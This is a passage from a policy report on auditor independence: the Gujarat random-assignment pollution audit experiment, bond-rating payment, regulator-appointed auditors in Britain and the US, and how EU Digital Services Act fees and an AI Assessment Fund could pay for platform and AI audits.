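The rules already included several safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the board every two years, and the board could strike off an auditor that filed false reports. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, which is stricter than the ten-year limit in the Digital Services Act.

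Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits produced unreliable information. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably did not take all the required measurements.

### How the experiment worked

The sample covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A random draw left 240 of them in the firm-pays system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other 233 plants. They paid these auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit. The researchers had raised this money themselves, so none of it came from the plants.

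Staff from engineering colleges then backchecked the readings by visiting plants unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of being backchecked. In the first year, the researchers set no penalty for inaccurate readings. In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

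Late in the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at plants in the firm-pays group, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with independent measurements in both groups.

### What the auditors reported

The table shows the results of these late backchecks. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely the readings varied.

| Measure | Firm-pays group | Assigned group |
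|---|---|---|
| Share of readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit, minus the share in backchecks | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Particulate readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings in the same range, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap between the auditor's reading and the backcheck | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 standard deviations too low |

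False reports of compliance were about 80% less common in the group whose auditors were assigned than in the group where firms paid their auditors. In the firm-pays group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% did according to backchecks.

The backchecks show no similar bunching just below the limit. The bunching in auditors' readings therefore can't be explained mainly by plants cleaning up only as much as the law requires. Auditors also reported readings just under the limit for some plants that were far below it. Inventing a plausible figure took less work than measuring a very low one, so some of the false readings came from auditors avoiding work rather than trying to help the client.

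But auditors also seem to have lied where it helped their clients most. In an earlier draft, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) compared the rate of false compliance reports for each pollutant with how often the board cited plants for it. In the firm-pays group, when a pollutant's share of citations was one percentage point higher, its rate of false compliance was about 0.8 points higher. In the assigned group, the difference was 0.6 points. This comparison covers only a handful of pollutants.

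The reform did not significantly change the share of plants that filed no audit report, compared with the firm-pays group. In each of the two years, that share was about 30% in the assigned group.

### The same auditors in both groups

The auditors who volunteered for the new scheme might have been more honest than the rest, which would make the scheme look more effective than it was. But nine audit firms worked in both groups in the first year and 15 did in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports on plants that had hired it with its reports on plants that had not.

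Across all auditors, readings in the assigned group were 15 percentage points less likely to show compliance. Among reports by the same firm, the difference was 18 points. The result is therefore not explained by differences between audit firms, or by the extra income, which a firm could have spent on better work for all its clients. A similar comparison that also used the backchecks found a difference in the same direction, but the sample was smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

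### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the assigned group. J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports the difference as 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The drop was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not significant.

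The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest fifth of readings, and the average improvement depends partly on a few extremely polluting plants in the firm-pays group. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the effect by almost half, to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had good reason to believe these readings were real, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

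The dirtiest plants probably responded most because only they had much to fear from an honest report. When the board's inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in less than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases.

The same team also tested more frequent government inspections and reported the work to 3ie, a non-profit that funds evaluations, in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). In preliminary results, doubling inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers said this was because too many steps separated an inspection from a penalty.

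The audit reform seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, though these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution causes.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot show what central payment achieved by itself. In the assigned group, auditors were randomly chosen, paid a much higher fee from a central pool, and subject to backchecks. These changes were all introduced at once, and a bonus for accuracy was added later. No group of plants chose its own auditors while the pool paid them, or paid auditors that someone else had chosen. The researchers thought the sample was too small to test each change separately.

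The model in the 2012 draft helps to show how the parts could work together. As before, p is the chance of exposure and L the auditor's loss from it. Let C be the future profit that a critical report costs the auditor. The smallest extra payment for which the auditor would falsify a report is then:

**price of a false report = pL − C**

The plant reduces its pollution, accepts the penalty that follows an honest report, or buys a false report, whichever costs least. If nobody checks the auditor, the chance that it is caught (p) is close to zero and the price of a false report is negative, so the auditor would falsify the report without extra payment, just to keep the client.

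In the earlier example, C was €0.8 million and L was €20 million. The price is minus €0.6 million at a 1% chance of exposure and €0.2 million at a 5% chance. If assignment also reduces C to zero, the price at a 5% chance rises to €1 million. Backchecks raise the chance of exposure, p, while assignment lowers C and a bonus for accuracy gives the auditor more to lose by lying.

The researchers argue that most of these changes would do little alone. If a central pool paid but plants still chose their auditors, plants could keep shopping for lenient ones. An auditor who was paid more but not backchecked could simply keep the extra money. Backchecks alone would leave auditors with a reason to build a reputation for leniency, and an assigned auditor could not do the work properly if the fee were too low. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

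Auditors in the assigned group reported more pollution from the start, a year before the bonus, so some of the effect did not depend on it. When the bonus began, the pollution they reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the existing trend. This suggests that the bonus helped too, although something else could have changed between the two years. The 2012 draft also contains a result that suggests the opposite. By a similar calculation, the share of readings that auditors reported as compliant rose when the bonus began, though the researchers thought their estimate of the trend was unreliable for that measure.

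There is also tentative evidence that backchecks made reports more accurate. After the colleges began checking plants in the firm-pays group, auditors who had recently had a client checked reported more accurately on plants in that group. Those plants still chose and paid their auditors, so the prospect of being caught may improve an audit even under that arrangement.

### What Gujarat did afterwards

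The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and backchecks in 2012, but they also needed the agreement of the High Court, which had created the audit system. The changes took effect in 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. Plants still pay for their audits, but J-PAL describes the cost as fixed. The board was still assigning auditors at random for 2020–21, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

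The board had still not introduced backchecks by 2019. Its officials read the audit reports but did not send anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suspects the reason may have been a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

Gujarat therefore adopted a weaker system than the one the researchers tested. Assignment lowers C, but without backchecks p may remain small, and a plant could still offer its auditor a bribe. India's national public auditor, CAG, later found that in every case it examined, environmental auditors had measured noise only in the daytime and the board had not challenged them. The fault was careless work rather than bias, but regular backchecks should catch faults like it.

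Other states were slower to change. In Odisha, an order from the state's pollution board, OSPCB (2017), said the board would choose auditors at random and pay them itself, and larger plants would pay the board 25,000 rupees a year. Plants that submitted such an audit would be exempt from routine inspections. But two years later, 3ie reported that Odisha had not changed its system in practice. National rules followed on 29 August 2025, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* says they provide for auditors to be assigned at random.

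### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit ratings offer a way to examine payment separately from backchecks and bonuses. A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Until 1974, Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors who subscribed to its ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its main competitor, Moody's, already did.

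In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same 797 corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because S&P could expect higher fees or because the issuer was less creditworthy.

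Comparing two ratings of the same bond rules out many other explanations, such as the recession of the mid-1970s, which should have affected both agencies. But the comparison covers only one change at one company, and S&P may have altered its methods or spent the new income on better analysis. A higher rating is also not necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before 1974.

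Two other studies, both cited by Duflo and colleagues, make that innocent explanation less likely. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of securities built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

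### Factory audits paid for by suppliers or buyers

Large brands often require audits of working conditions at the factories that supply them. Auditors check wages, working hours, safety and child labour against a code of conduct. The supplier pays for some audits and the buyer pays for others.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring global supply chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had visited the factory before, which fits the concern that familiarity makes auditors more lenient. Less experienced teams, less trained teams and all-male teams also reported fewer violations.

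This study is closer than the Gujarat experiment to an audit of a platform, because factory auditors interview people and interpret what they find. However, nobody assigned the payer at random. Buyers may pay when they already suspect a problem, while suppliers may be more willing to pay when they expect to pass. The study also had no backchecks to show how many violations the auditors had missed, so a shorter list of violations could reflect a better factory rather than a less thorough audit. Buyers aren't neutral payers either, since a brand that depends on a cheap supplier may not want to hear about every violation.

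### From measurable pollution to judgement

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* calls it reasonable to assume that an adapted version of the scheme tested in Gujarat would produce similar results in other audit markets. Duflo and colleagues, who ran the experiment and are part of J-PAL's network, are more cautious and warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

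The results call for caution partly because the old system worked so badly. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) calls it a "very bad, even disingenuous, baseline" and doubts that anyone needed an expensive experiment to show that independent auditors do better. That criticism is too harsh, because the experiment measured the size of the problem and helped persuade the board to act. But the starting point does matter, because Gujarat's auditors often invented readings, while platform auditors gave most of their clients at least one negative conclusion. A reform of platform audits would have fewer fabrications to prevent, so it is unlikely to cut false reports by 80%.

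Another difference is that a pollution reading can be checked against a second measurement, though some platform duties also allow this. A second team could compare a new sample of moderation decisions with a transparency report, or search a repository for known advertisements, as the researcher who tested X's repository did. At an AI developer, the team could repeat a safety test on the same version of a model. Backchecks should work well in these cases if the second team has the same access as the auditor and the system has not changed since the audit.

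They would work less well for a duty as vague as reducing systemic risks. Two careful auditors could honestly disagree about whether a platform had done enough. A bonus for agreeing with the backcheck would encourage auditors to guess what the second team would think, and many would probably settle on the most conventional answer. A backcheck could still show whether the auditor had done the tests it claimed, but it could rarely prove that a lenient judgement was dishonest.

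The chance of exposure, p, is therefore likely to stay low in audits that rest on judgement. Fines and backchecks are less effective there, so it matters more to reduce C, the profit that the auditor loses by being critical, which assignment does directly. The bond ratings support this, because they too were matters of judgement and seem to have changed with the payer. None of this evidence shows that assignment would be enough without backchecks. Gujarat's current system has not had a comparable test.

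Auditors of complex companies would also need longer assignments. Gujarat's auditors could learn what they needed in a few days at each plant, while a new auditor of a large platform may need months. In their 2012 draft, Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors of large companies' accounts could stay with an assigned client for about five years, unless a regulator found their work grossly inadequate.

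## Auditors appointed by a regulator or a public body

Random assignment suited Gujarat partly because hundreds of plants needed much the same short audit. Where audits differ more, someone has to judge which auditors can do the work. Public bodies in Britain already choose auditors for some financial firms and most local councils, and the US Senate once voted to introduce a similar system for credit ratings.

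### How appointment works

The appointing body usually first sets up a panel of auditors. Auditors apply, show that they have the skills and staff, and join for one or more types of work. A strict entry test keeps out weak auditors but leaves fewer to choose from.

When a company is due for an audit, the body rules out panel members with a conflict of interest, such as a firm that helped design the system it would examine. It has to ask both the company and the auditor about their dealings, since outsiders rarely know what contracts they have signed with each other.

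The body then matches an auditor to the company. A lottery is the hardest method to manipulate, but it ignores how well the auditor suits the company. A rota shares out the work evenly, but a company can see whose turn is coming and offer that auditor other business in advance. In a tender, the body can compare bidders' plans and prices, though the lowest bidder may do the least thorough audit. If officials pick the auditor they think best, auditors have a reason to please those officials. A body can also combine methods, for example by drawing lots among the three best bids.

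Next, the body sets the fee or accepts the tender price, and decides who signs the contract. Whoever signs it can normally instruct the auditor, claim damages for poor work and end the engagement.

Finally, a company that sees the draft report first can correct factual errors, but it can also press the auditor to soften a conclusion before the regulator knows about it. Sending the draft to both at once would let the company correct errors while the regulator sees what changes.

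### Skilled person reviews in British finance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms behave. If it is worried about a firm, it can order a review by an outside expert, called a "skilled person", under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act. The expert may be an accountant, lawyer, actuary or technology specialist. The FCA decides what the review will cover, and the firm pays.

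Usually the firm proposes a reviewer, the FCA approves the choice and the firm signs the contract. But the FCA can hire the reviewer itself from a panel covering 12 subject areas. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*, the regulator runs a tender where appropriate and compares bidders' technical ability, resources, conflicts of interest and commercial terms.

A reviewer hired by the firm normally reports through the firm, which can comment in writing before the FCA receives the report. A reviewer hired by the FCA reports to it directly. In either case, the FCA considers whether the reviewer has "enough detachment", for example from its own earlier work for the firm, under *SUP 5.4 Appointment and reporting process*. The FCA may still accept the firm's regular auditor if that would save money.

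The FCA ordered 31 reviews in 2025/26, and 11 firms carried them out, according to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. The FCA appointed the reviewer in only five cases. It ordered eight more reviews between April and June 2026 and appointed none of the reviewers itself.

The 19 reviews that ended in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. Three of them, in the insurance sector, cost about £625,000 in total, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026). The other 16 therefore averaged about £2.9 million.

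The FCA does not explain why it appoints so few reviewers itself, but one likely reason is that it would then have to run the tender, manage the contract and answer for the bill. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK further thoughts on skilled persons reports* (2013) complained that the rules gave firms little assurance about costs. Under the rules, a reviewer hired by the firm was expected to warn the firm if the work was likely to go over budget, but a reviewer hired by the regulator was not clearly required to do the same. The FCA's handbook still mentions such a warning only where the firm appoints the reviewer.

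Even when the firm chooses the reviewer, it has less control than a platform has over its auditor under the Digital Services Act. The FCA sets the questions and can reject the firm's candidate. A review is also a single job, so the reviewer does not depend on the firm for renewal the next year, although it may hope to sell the firm other services. These reports are generally confidential, so outsiders cannot test whether reviewers hired by the FCA are stricter than those hired by firms.

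A regulator can also limit a firm's choice of auditor without choosing for it. In 2014 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, told firms to look for reviewers on its panel and submit a shortlist for approval, according to CMS Law-Now's *The PRA's use of skilled persons reports* (2014). The FCA lets firms propose a reviewer from outside its panel.

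Since January 2025, the FCA's *CTPS 13.4 Appointment and reporting process* has set similar rules for "critical third parties". These are suppliers, such as cloud-computing companies, that the government has designated because much of the financial system depends on them. A British regulator can therefore sometimes appoint the reviewer of a technology company.

### English councils and their late audits

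In English local government, an outside body called Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) selects auditors for the councils and police bodies that opt in to its scheme. It also sets the auditors' fees and manages their contracts, according to PSAA's *Our Business Plan to 31 March 2028* (2025). The councils' own association, the Local Government Association, set up PSAA after the government abolished the Audit Commission, which had overseen local audit.

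PSAA publishes its appointments in five-year blocks, most recently for 2023/24 to 2027/28. A council in the scheme that dislikes a critical report can't simply hire another auditor the following year.

This arrangement protects auditors from their clients, but many councils still went years without audited accounts. PSAA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* dates the delays to 2018 and mentions regulatory reforms and capacity problems. EY's *From reset to recovery* attributes them to complex accounting, a lack of resources in councils' finance teams and a fragile audit market. EY is an audit firm, so it has some interest in spreading the blame, but its list broadly agrees with PSAA's.

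The government responded with "backstop" dates, by which councils must publish their accounts with an audit opinion even if the auditor has not finished. Auditors who run out of time must issue a disclaimer of opinion or otherwise qualify their conclusions. The first date, 13 December 2024, covered all years up to 2022/23, and 84% of bodies published, according to the government's *Addressing the local audit backlog in England*.

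EY says the deadlines cleared the backlog but calls this "just a starting point". An auditor can meet the deadline by issuing a disclaimer of opinion, but residents then don't learn whether the accounts are right, and the next auditor has to start from figures that nobody has fully checked.

The government also announced a wider overhaul in December 2024. From 2027, a new public body, the Local Audit Office, will take over PSAA's role of appointing auditors, according to PSAA's *February 2026 update* (2026). It will also oversee audit quality, according to the *Local Audit Transition Plan*. In July 2026 the government named PSAA's former chair, Bill Butler, as the office's first chair (MHCLG, *Local Audit Office chair*).

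Other changes are meant to keep auditors in the market. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd December 2025* (2025) reports that every firm with a local audit contract agreed to extend it by two years, to the end of 2029–30. The government also raised the size thresholds in the audit rules to free up auditors' time. It plans to replace 134 councils with 38 larger ones, according to PSAA's *August 2026 update* (2026), so the new office will probably have to rearrange many appointments soon after it takes over.

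The backlog shows a danger of central appointment. If one body misjudges the fee or the number of auditors available, every client in its scheme can suffer at once. But the backlog is not good evidence that councils should choose their own auditors, because that would not have created more auditors or simplified the accounts.

### The American plan for credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities built from bundles of mortgages chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated them. The agencies gave many of these securities high ratings, but later downgraded 90% of those they rated in 2006 and 2007 to below investment grade. *Credit Rating Agency Review Board* (Dyess, 2015) takes the 90% figure from a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

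In 2010 Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed that a new board choose the credit rating agency to give each such security its initial rating. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) reproduces the text. Agencies would apply to the board, which would decide who was qualified to rate each type of security. When an issuer asked for a rating, the board would select an agency by a published method, perhaps a lottery or rotation. The method could not take the issuer's preference into account.

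An agency could refuse an assignment if it explained why in writing, and the SEC would publish the explanation. Agencies could charge any reasonable fee unless the board decided to regulate fees. The board would evaluate each agency every year on how the securities it had rated performed and how accurate its ratings were compared with those of its competitors. It could then give a larger share of the work to agencies that did better.

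Investors would hold a majority of the board's seats. Issuers and rating agencies would have at least one seat each, and at least one member would be independent. The agencies would fund the board through fees.

The Senate approved the plan 64 to 35. According to Dyess, Representative Barney Frank then had it removed during negotiations between the two chambers because he thought too many questions about its effects were unresolved. The rating industry had also objected strongly. As a compromise, Congress told the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate.

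The SEC's study, published on 18 December 2012, compared an assignment system with changes to an existing disclosure programme and with other ways of paying agencies, according to Orrick. It recommended none of them and proposed a roundtable instead. According to the study, issuers could still shop for better ratings under the assignment plan, because it allowed them to buy extra ones after the assigned agency had reported, and some agencies might not take part.

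More than 25 experts attended the roundtable in May 2013, according to Carrier Management (2013), but no assignment system followed. In 2014 the SEC adopted rules that separated agencies' sales work from their ratings and required agencies to review past ratings that a conflict of interest might have affected. The version of the US Code published by PolicyRisk still includes the instruction to consider assignment, so the SEC could return to the idea without a new law.

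The plan therefore failed before anyone could test whether assignment would have made ratings more accurate. Its history is evidence of how hard it is to take the choice away from an established industry.

### What can go wrong, and what can be done about it

An appointing body may choose the wrong auditor. A firm that knows online marketplaces might struggle with a video platform's recommender system. Dividing the panel by subject, as the FCA does, reduces this risk. So does letting auditors decline work they can't do, as the Franken plan proposed. The company should also be able to object to an auditor that has a conflict of interest or plainly lacks the skills, but not to name its preferred auditor.

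A shortage of auditors is harder to fix. When the SEC asked for comments in 2011, three agencies had produced about 94% of outstanding ratings of these complex securities, so a lottery would often have picked one of the same three. At the 2013 roundtable, Jules Kroll, who ran a smaller agency, said gaining the expertise for one new type of security took nine to twelve months and could cost millions of dollars. Few firms will spend that much without some prospect of work.

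An appointing body can offer that prospect by reserving some contracts for new entrants and guaranteeing them several years of work. Dyess also describes a fund that would pay less experienced agencies to produce unpublished practice ratings. The board could also use these as a backcheck by comparing them with the official ratings. As a last resort, a public body could employ auditors itself, a possibility the LGA raised in its response to the government's plans for the Local Audit Office.

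Steady demand also helps, because a specialist firm would find it hard to keep staff on irregular work. Wiles (2025), in *FCA publishes skilled persons data for Q2 2025*, reports that the FCA ordered six reviews between July and September 2025, compared with 14 in the same months of 2024. Yearly platform audits are much easier to plan for.

Fees are another weak point. A public body under pressure to keep costs down may set them too low, and the auditor will then either test less or leave. If it sets them too high, the companies that pay will rightly complain. The body can limit both problems by collecting figures on the hours audits actually take, consulting on fees every year (as PSAA has done for 2026/27), and approving extra money when an auditor finds a problem that needs more tests. It should also warn the company about likely overruns, which would answer the complaint from Herbert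 Smith Freehills Kramer.

An auditor guaranteed a share of the work has less reason to do it well. Suppose five auditors share 25 platform audits equally, and each audit brings a profit of €0.4 million, as in the earlier example. An auditor that skimps on testing and saves €0.1 million per audit gains €0.5 million a year. If assignment ignores quality, the auditor loses nothing. If the appointing body takes two audits a year away from any auditor it catches skimping, the auditor loses €0.8 million the following year. Skimping then becomes unprofitable once the chance of being caught exceeds about 63%, and this threshold is lower if the penalty lasts longer.

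Having a regulator or public body appoint auditors works only if that body can recognise good work. The Franken board could have judged ratings by waiting to see which securities defaulted. Platform audits have no comparable outcome to check, so the appointing body would have to inspect auditors' files and repeat some of their tests. It should be slow to reward auditors just for finding many breaches, because they would soon learn to report more.

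Someone could still capture the appointing body itself. Dyess expects large investors to compete for seats on a rating board, and suggests that members might treat the job as a route to well-paid work in the industry. The Franken plan forbade members to accept loans or valuable gifts from agencies, issuers or investors, with narrow exceptions. Members who began negotiating for a job with one of them had to disclose this at once and withdraw from decisions that involved it. A waiting period before they could take such a job would have been stronger. Choosing auditors by lottery also gives a captured official less influence over each appointment, although somebody still decides which auditors are on the panel.

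Auditors may also try to please the body that appoints them. Reginald Imamura, who chaired a trade group for the structured finance industry, raised this objection at the roundtable. Dyess replies that pleasing a board is better than pleasing an issuer if the board rewards accuracy. That is a fair answer for ratings, but a regulator that both appoints the auditor and fines the company may seem to want breaches found, so an auditor hoping to be appointed again could be too harsh. Choosing auditors by lot, or giving the choice to a body that does not bring cases against platforms, would reduce this risk.

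### What the Commission could do under EU law

The European Commission cannot start appointing platform auditors on its own. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act leaves the choice to the platform. It also lets the Commission write more detailed rules about the audits. EurLexa's text of the delegated regulation shows that these rules cover matters such as the checks a platform must make before hiring an auditor, audit methods and report templates. Under the EU treaties, such rules may not change the essential elements of a law, and who selects the auditor is very probably an essential element.

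Lawmakers would therefore have to amend Article 37 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission would propose the change, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would both have to agree. The amendment would need to name the appointing body, say how it selects auditors and sets fees, and remove the platform's power to end the contract. It should also require the auditor to send the report to the Commission and the platform at the same time. Currently, the platform receives the report first and passes it on.

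A smaller amendment could copy the FCA's usual practice and let platforms propose an auditor for the Commission's approval. This would be easier to run, and the Commission could ask why a platform wanted to replace an auditor that had just criticised it. But the platform would still choose the candidates, so auditors would have a reason to please it.

Under Article 72, in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, the Commission can already appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor whether a platform complies. The same article lets it order a platform to give access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them. Under Article 69, in the same chapter, the appointed experts and auditors can join the Commission's inspections. A separate European Commission regulation requires these experts to be independent of the platform, and Prighter's *Recital 143* adds that the Commission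 should rotate the auditors it appoints. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, contains a similar power, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 to 43)*.

The Commission could use Article 72 to recheck some platform audits without a new law. For example, it could hire a second auditor to repeat tests of moderation decisions at a few randomly chosen platforms each year and compare the results with the published audits. It could also send experts to examine the points on which a platform's auditor reached no conclusion.

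These powers do not replace the yearly audit. An auditor appointed under Article 72 helps the Commission supervise the platform, and the Act does not require the auditor to publish an opinion on every duty. The platform would still hire its own auditor under Article 37 and could replace it after a critical report, as X did with FTI.

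## Payment from levies, pooled funds or insurers

A firm that pays its auditor directly can press for a smaller audit budget, even if it cannot choose the auditor. The money can instead come through a levy, a pooled fund or an insurer.

### How a levy works

A levy's base is the quantity it is charged on, such as users, profit or spending, and its rate is the charge per unit of that base. It may also have a cap on what any one firm owes. A collector gathers the money and a spending authority decides how to use it, though one body can do both.

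Lawmakers can fix either the rate or the total. With a fixed rate, each firm owes:

**payment = rate × the firm's base**

The fund then grows or shrinks with the base, whatever the audits cost. The alternative is to estimate the cost first and divide it among the firms:

**payment = estimated cost × the firm's base / the sum of all firms' bases**

This always raises the estimated amount, but each firm's bill depends on the size of the others.

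Neither formula depends on the auditor's conclusion, so a firm can't lower its bill by finding a more lenient auditor. The firm can still lobby for a smaller total budget, and the PCAOB's levy has not removed that risk.

### The Digital Services Act's supervisory fee

The Digital Services Act's supervisory fee uses the second formula. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), the European Commission bases the fee on each platform's average number of monthly users in the EU and adjusts it if the platform was designated for only part of the year.

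No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year. If the provider belongs to a group with consolidated accounts, the cap is 0.05% of the whole group's net income. The Commission charges any amount above the cap to the providers that are still below theirs, again in proportion to users, and repeats this until it has allocated the full cost.

The Commission publishes its cost estimate by the end of June. Platforms send in their accounts by the end of August, receive a provisional bill by the end of September and have two weeks to comment. The Commission makes its final decision by the end of November, and payment is due by 31 December. A platform that withholds its accounts loses the cap for that year.

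In 2025 the European Commission charged €54.8 million to pay for its work in 2026 (*Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026). The money is "assigned revenue", which the Commission can spend only on supervising these platforms. For 2025 it had estimated costs of €58.2 million but spent €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It must deduct the surplus of €15.7 million from the costs it charges for 2027. A supervisor that sets its own budget has some reason to ask for too much, and this rule limits what it can gain by doing so.

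The fee does not pay for the yearly audits under Article 37. But it does cover the Commission's monitoring powers, so it could probably already pay for the second auditors that the Commission may appoint under Article 72. At the €2 million per audit assumed earlier, the 2025 surplus would have paid for seven full audits. Using the fee to fund the yearly audits of all 28 designated services would cost about €56 million, roughly doubling the fee. Most of that would not be a new cost to the platforms, which already pay their auditors.

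### Why a loss-making firm pays nothing

A cap set at 0.05% of profit is zero for a firm with no profit. The table applies the Commission's method to three hypothetical platforms that must together cover €40 million.

| Platform | Monthly EU users | Worldwide profit | Share by users | Cap | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 million | €80 billion | €20 million | €40 million | €32 million |
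| B | 100 million | €16 billion | €10 million | €8 million | €8 million |
| C | 100 million | Loss | €10 million | €0 | €0 |

Platform A has half the users but pays 80% of the cost, because it covers €2 million for B and €10 million for C. According to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025), Meta and TikTok objected that the method burdens profitable firms and exempts loss-making platforms with many users.

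The exemption is deliberate. In a memorandum published with the rules, the European Commission explained that the cap reflects a provider's ability to pay, should not affect loss-making providers, and also suits non-profit platforms. The exemption is reasonable for Wikipedia, but it works badly for a company that makes a loss because it is spending billions of dollars on growth.

Many frontier developers have made losses. ChatGPT will probably face its first supervisory fee in late 2027, and if OpenAI made a loss in 2026, the other platforms will pay its share. The cap is based on the profit of the whole group, so a loss-making AI laboratory inside a profitable technology company would still pay, while an independent laboratory with the same models and losses would not, even though this difference affects neither the risk to the public nor the cost of an audit.

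Lawmakers could keep some protection for small firms by adding a minimum fee, or by basing the cap on revenue or spending instead of profit. They could exempt charities separately.

### The court cases over the fee

TikTok asked the EU's General Court to annul its fee for 2023. The dispute was about how the Commission had counted users. Platforms counted users in different ways and some kept their methods confidential, so the Commission used estimates from two data companies, SensorTower and Similarweb. It described its method in an annex to each platform's bill.

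In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court accepted that the Commission could use one method for all platforms and did not have to adopt their own figures. But it held that the method was an essential part of the fee and so belonged in a delegated act, a type of regulation to which the European Parliament and the Council can object. The court annulled TikTok's fee on that ground and, according to a press release from the EU's courts, annulled Meta's for the same reason on the same day, 10 September 2025.

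The General Court kept the fee decisions in force until the Commission corrects the method, for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, so the platforms did not get their money back. The court had found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and it feared that immediate refunds would leave the Commission without the means to supervise platforms.

TikTok also challenged the use of group profit for the cap and the transfer of uncollected amounts to other platforms. The court did not rule on either point, because it decided the case on the counting method alone. The rules under which loss-making firms pay nothing and other platforms cover their share can therefore still be challenged.

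The Commission appealed the Meta judgment on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*, and the TikTok judgment is also under appeal. The Commission counted eleven cases about the fee in the EU courts by the end of March 2026, involving companies such as Google, Amazon and Zalando. In the newer cases, companies contest the use of group-wide profits and the user figures, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

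Even so, every platform paid its 2025 fee on time. A company that thinks a compulsory levy is unlawful can sue, but it still has to fund the supervisor while the case continues. The litigation also suggests that a levy needs to be based on something outsiders can measure, and that lawmakers should decide how to measure it before sending the first bill.

### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that leading AI developers contribute to a common AI Assessment Fund. Each might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI (long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips). The fund would select and pay the assessors. This combines a pooled fund with assignment, so a developer could not replace a critical assessor or cut the assessor's budget.

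If contributions are based on capital spending, a company that loses money while building data centres still pays. Koivula and Tlaie estimate contributions of $10 million to $50 million per company, or about 0.05% of the top companies' capital spending, which ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion. They compare this with what companies in the S&P 500 share index pay for their financial audits.

Contributions would rise with investment. The table assumes four large companies each spend between $145 billion and $220 billion in 2026. It applies the 0.05% rate to all of that spending and, as an illustration, to half of it.

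| Assumed capital spending, 2026 | Contribution on all of it | Contribution on half of it |
|---|---|---|
| $220 billion | $110 million | $55 million |
| $205 billion | $103 million | $51 million |
| $170 billion | $85 million | $43 million |
| $145 billion | $73 million | $36 million |
| Total: $740 billion | $370 million | $185 million |

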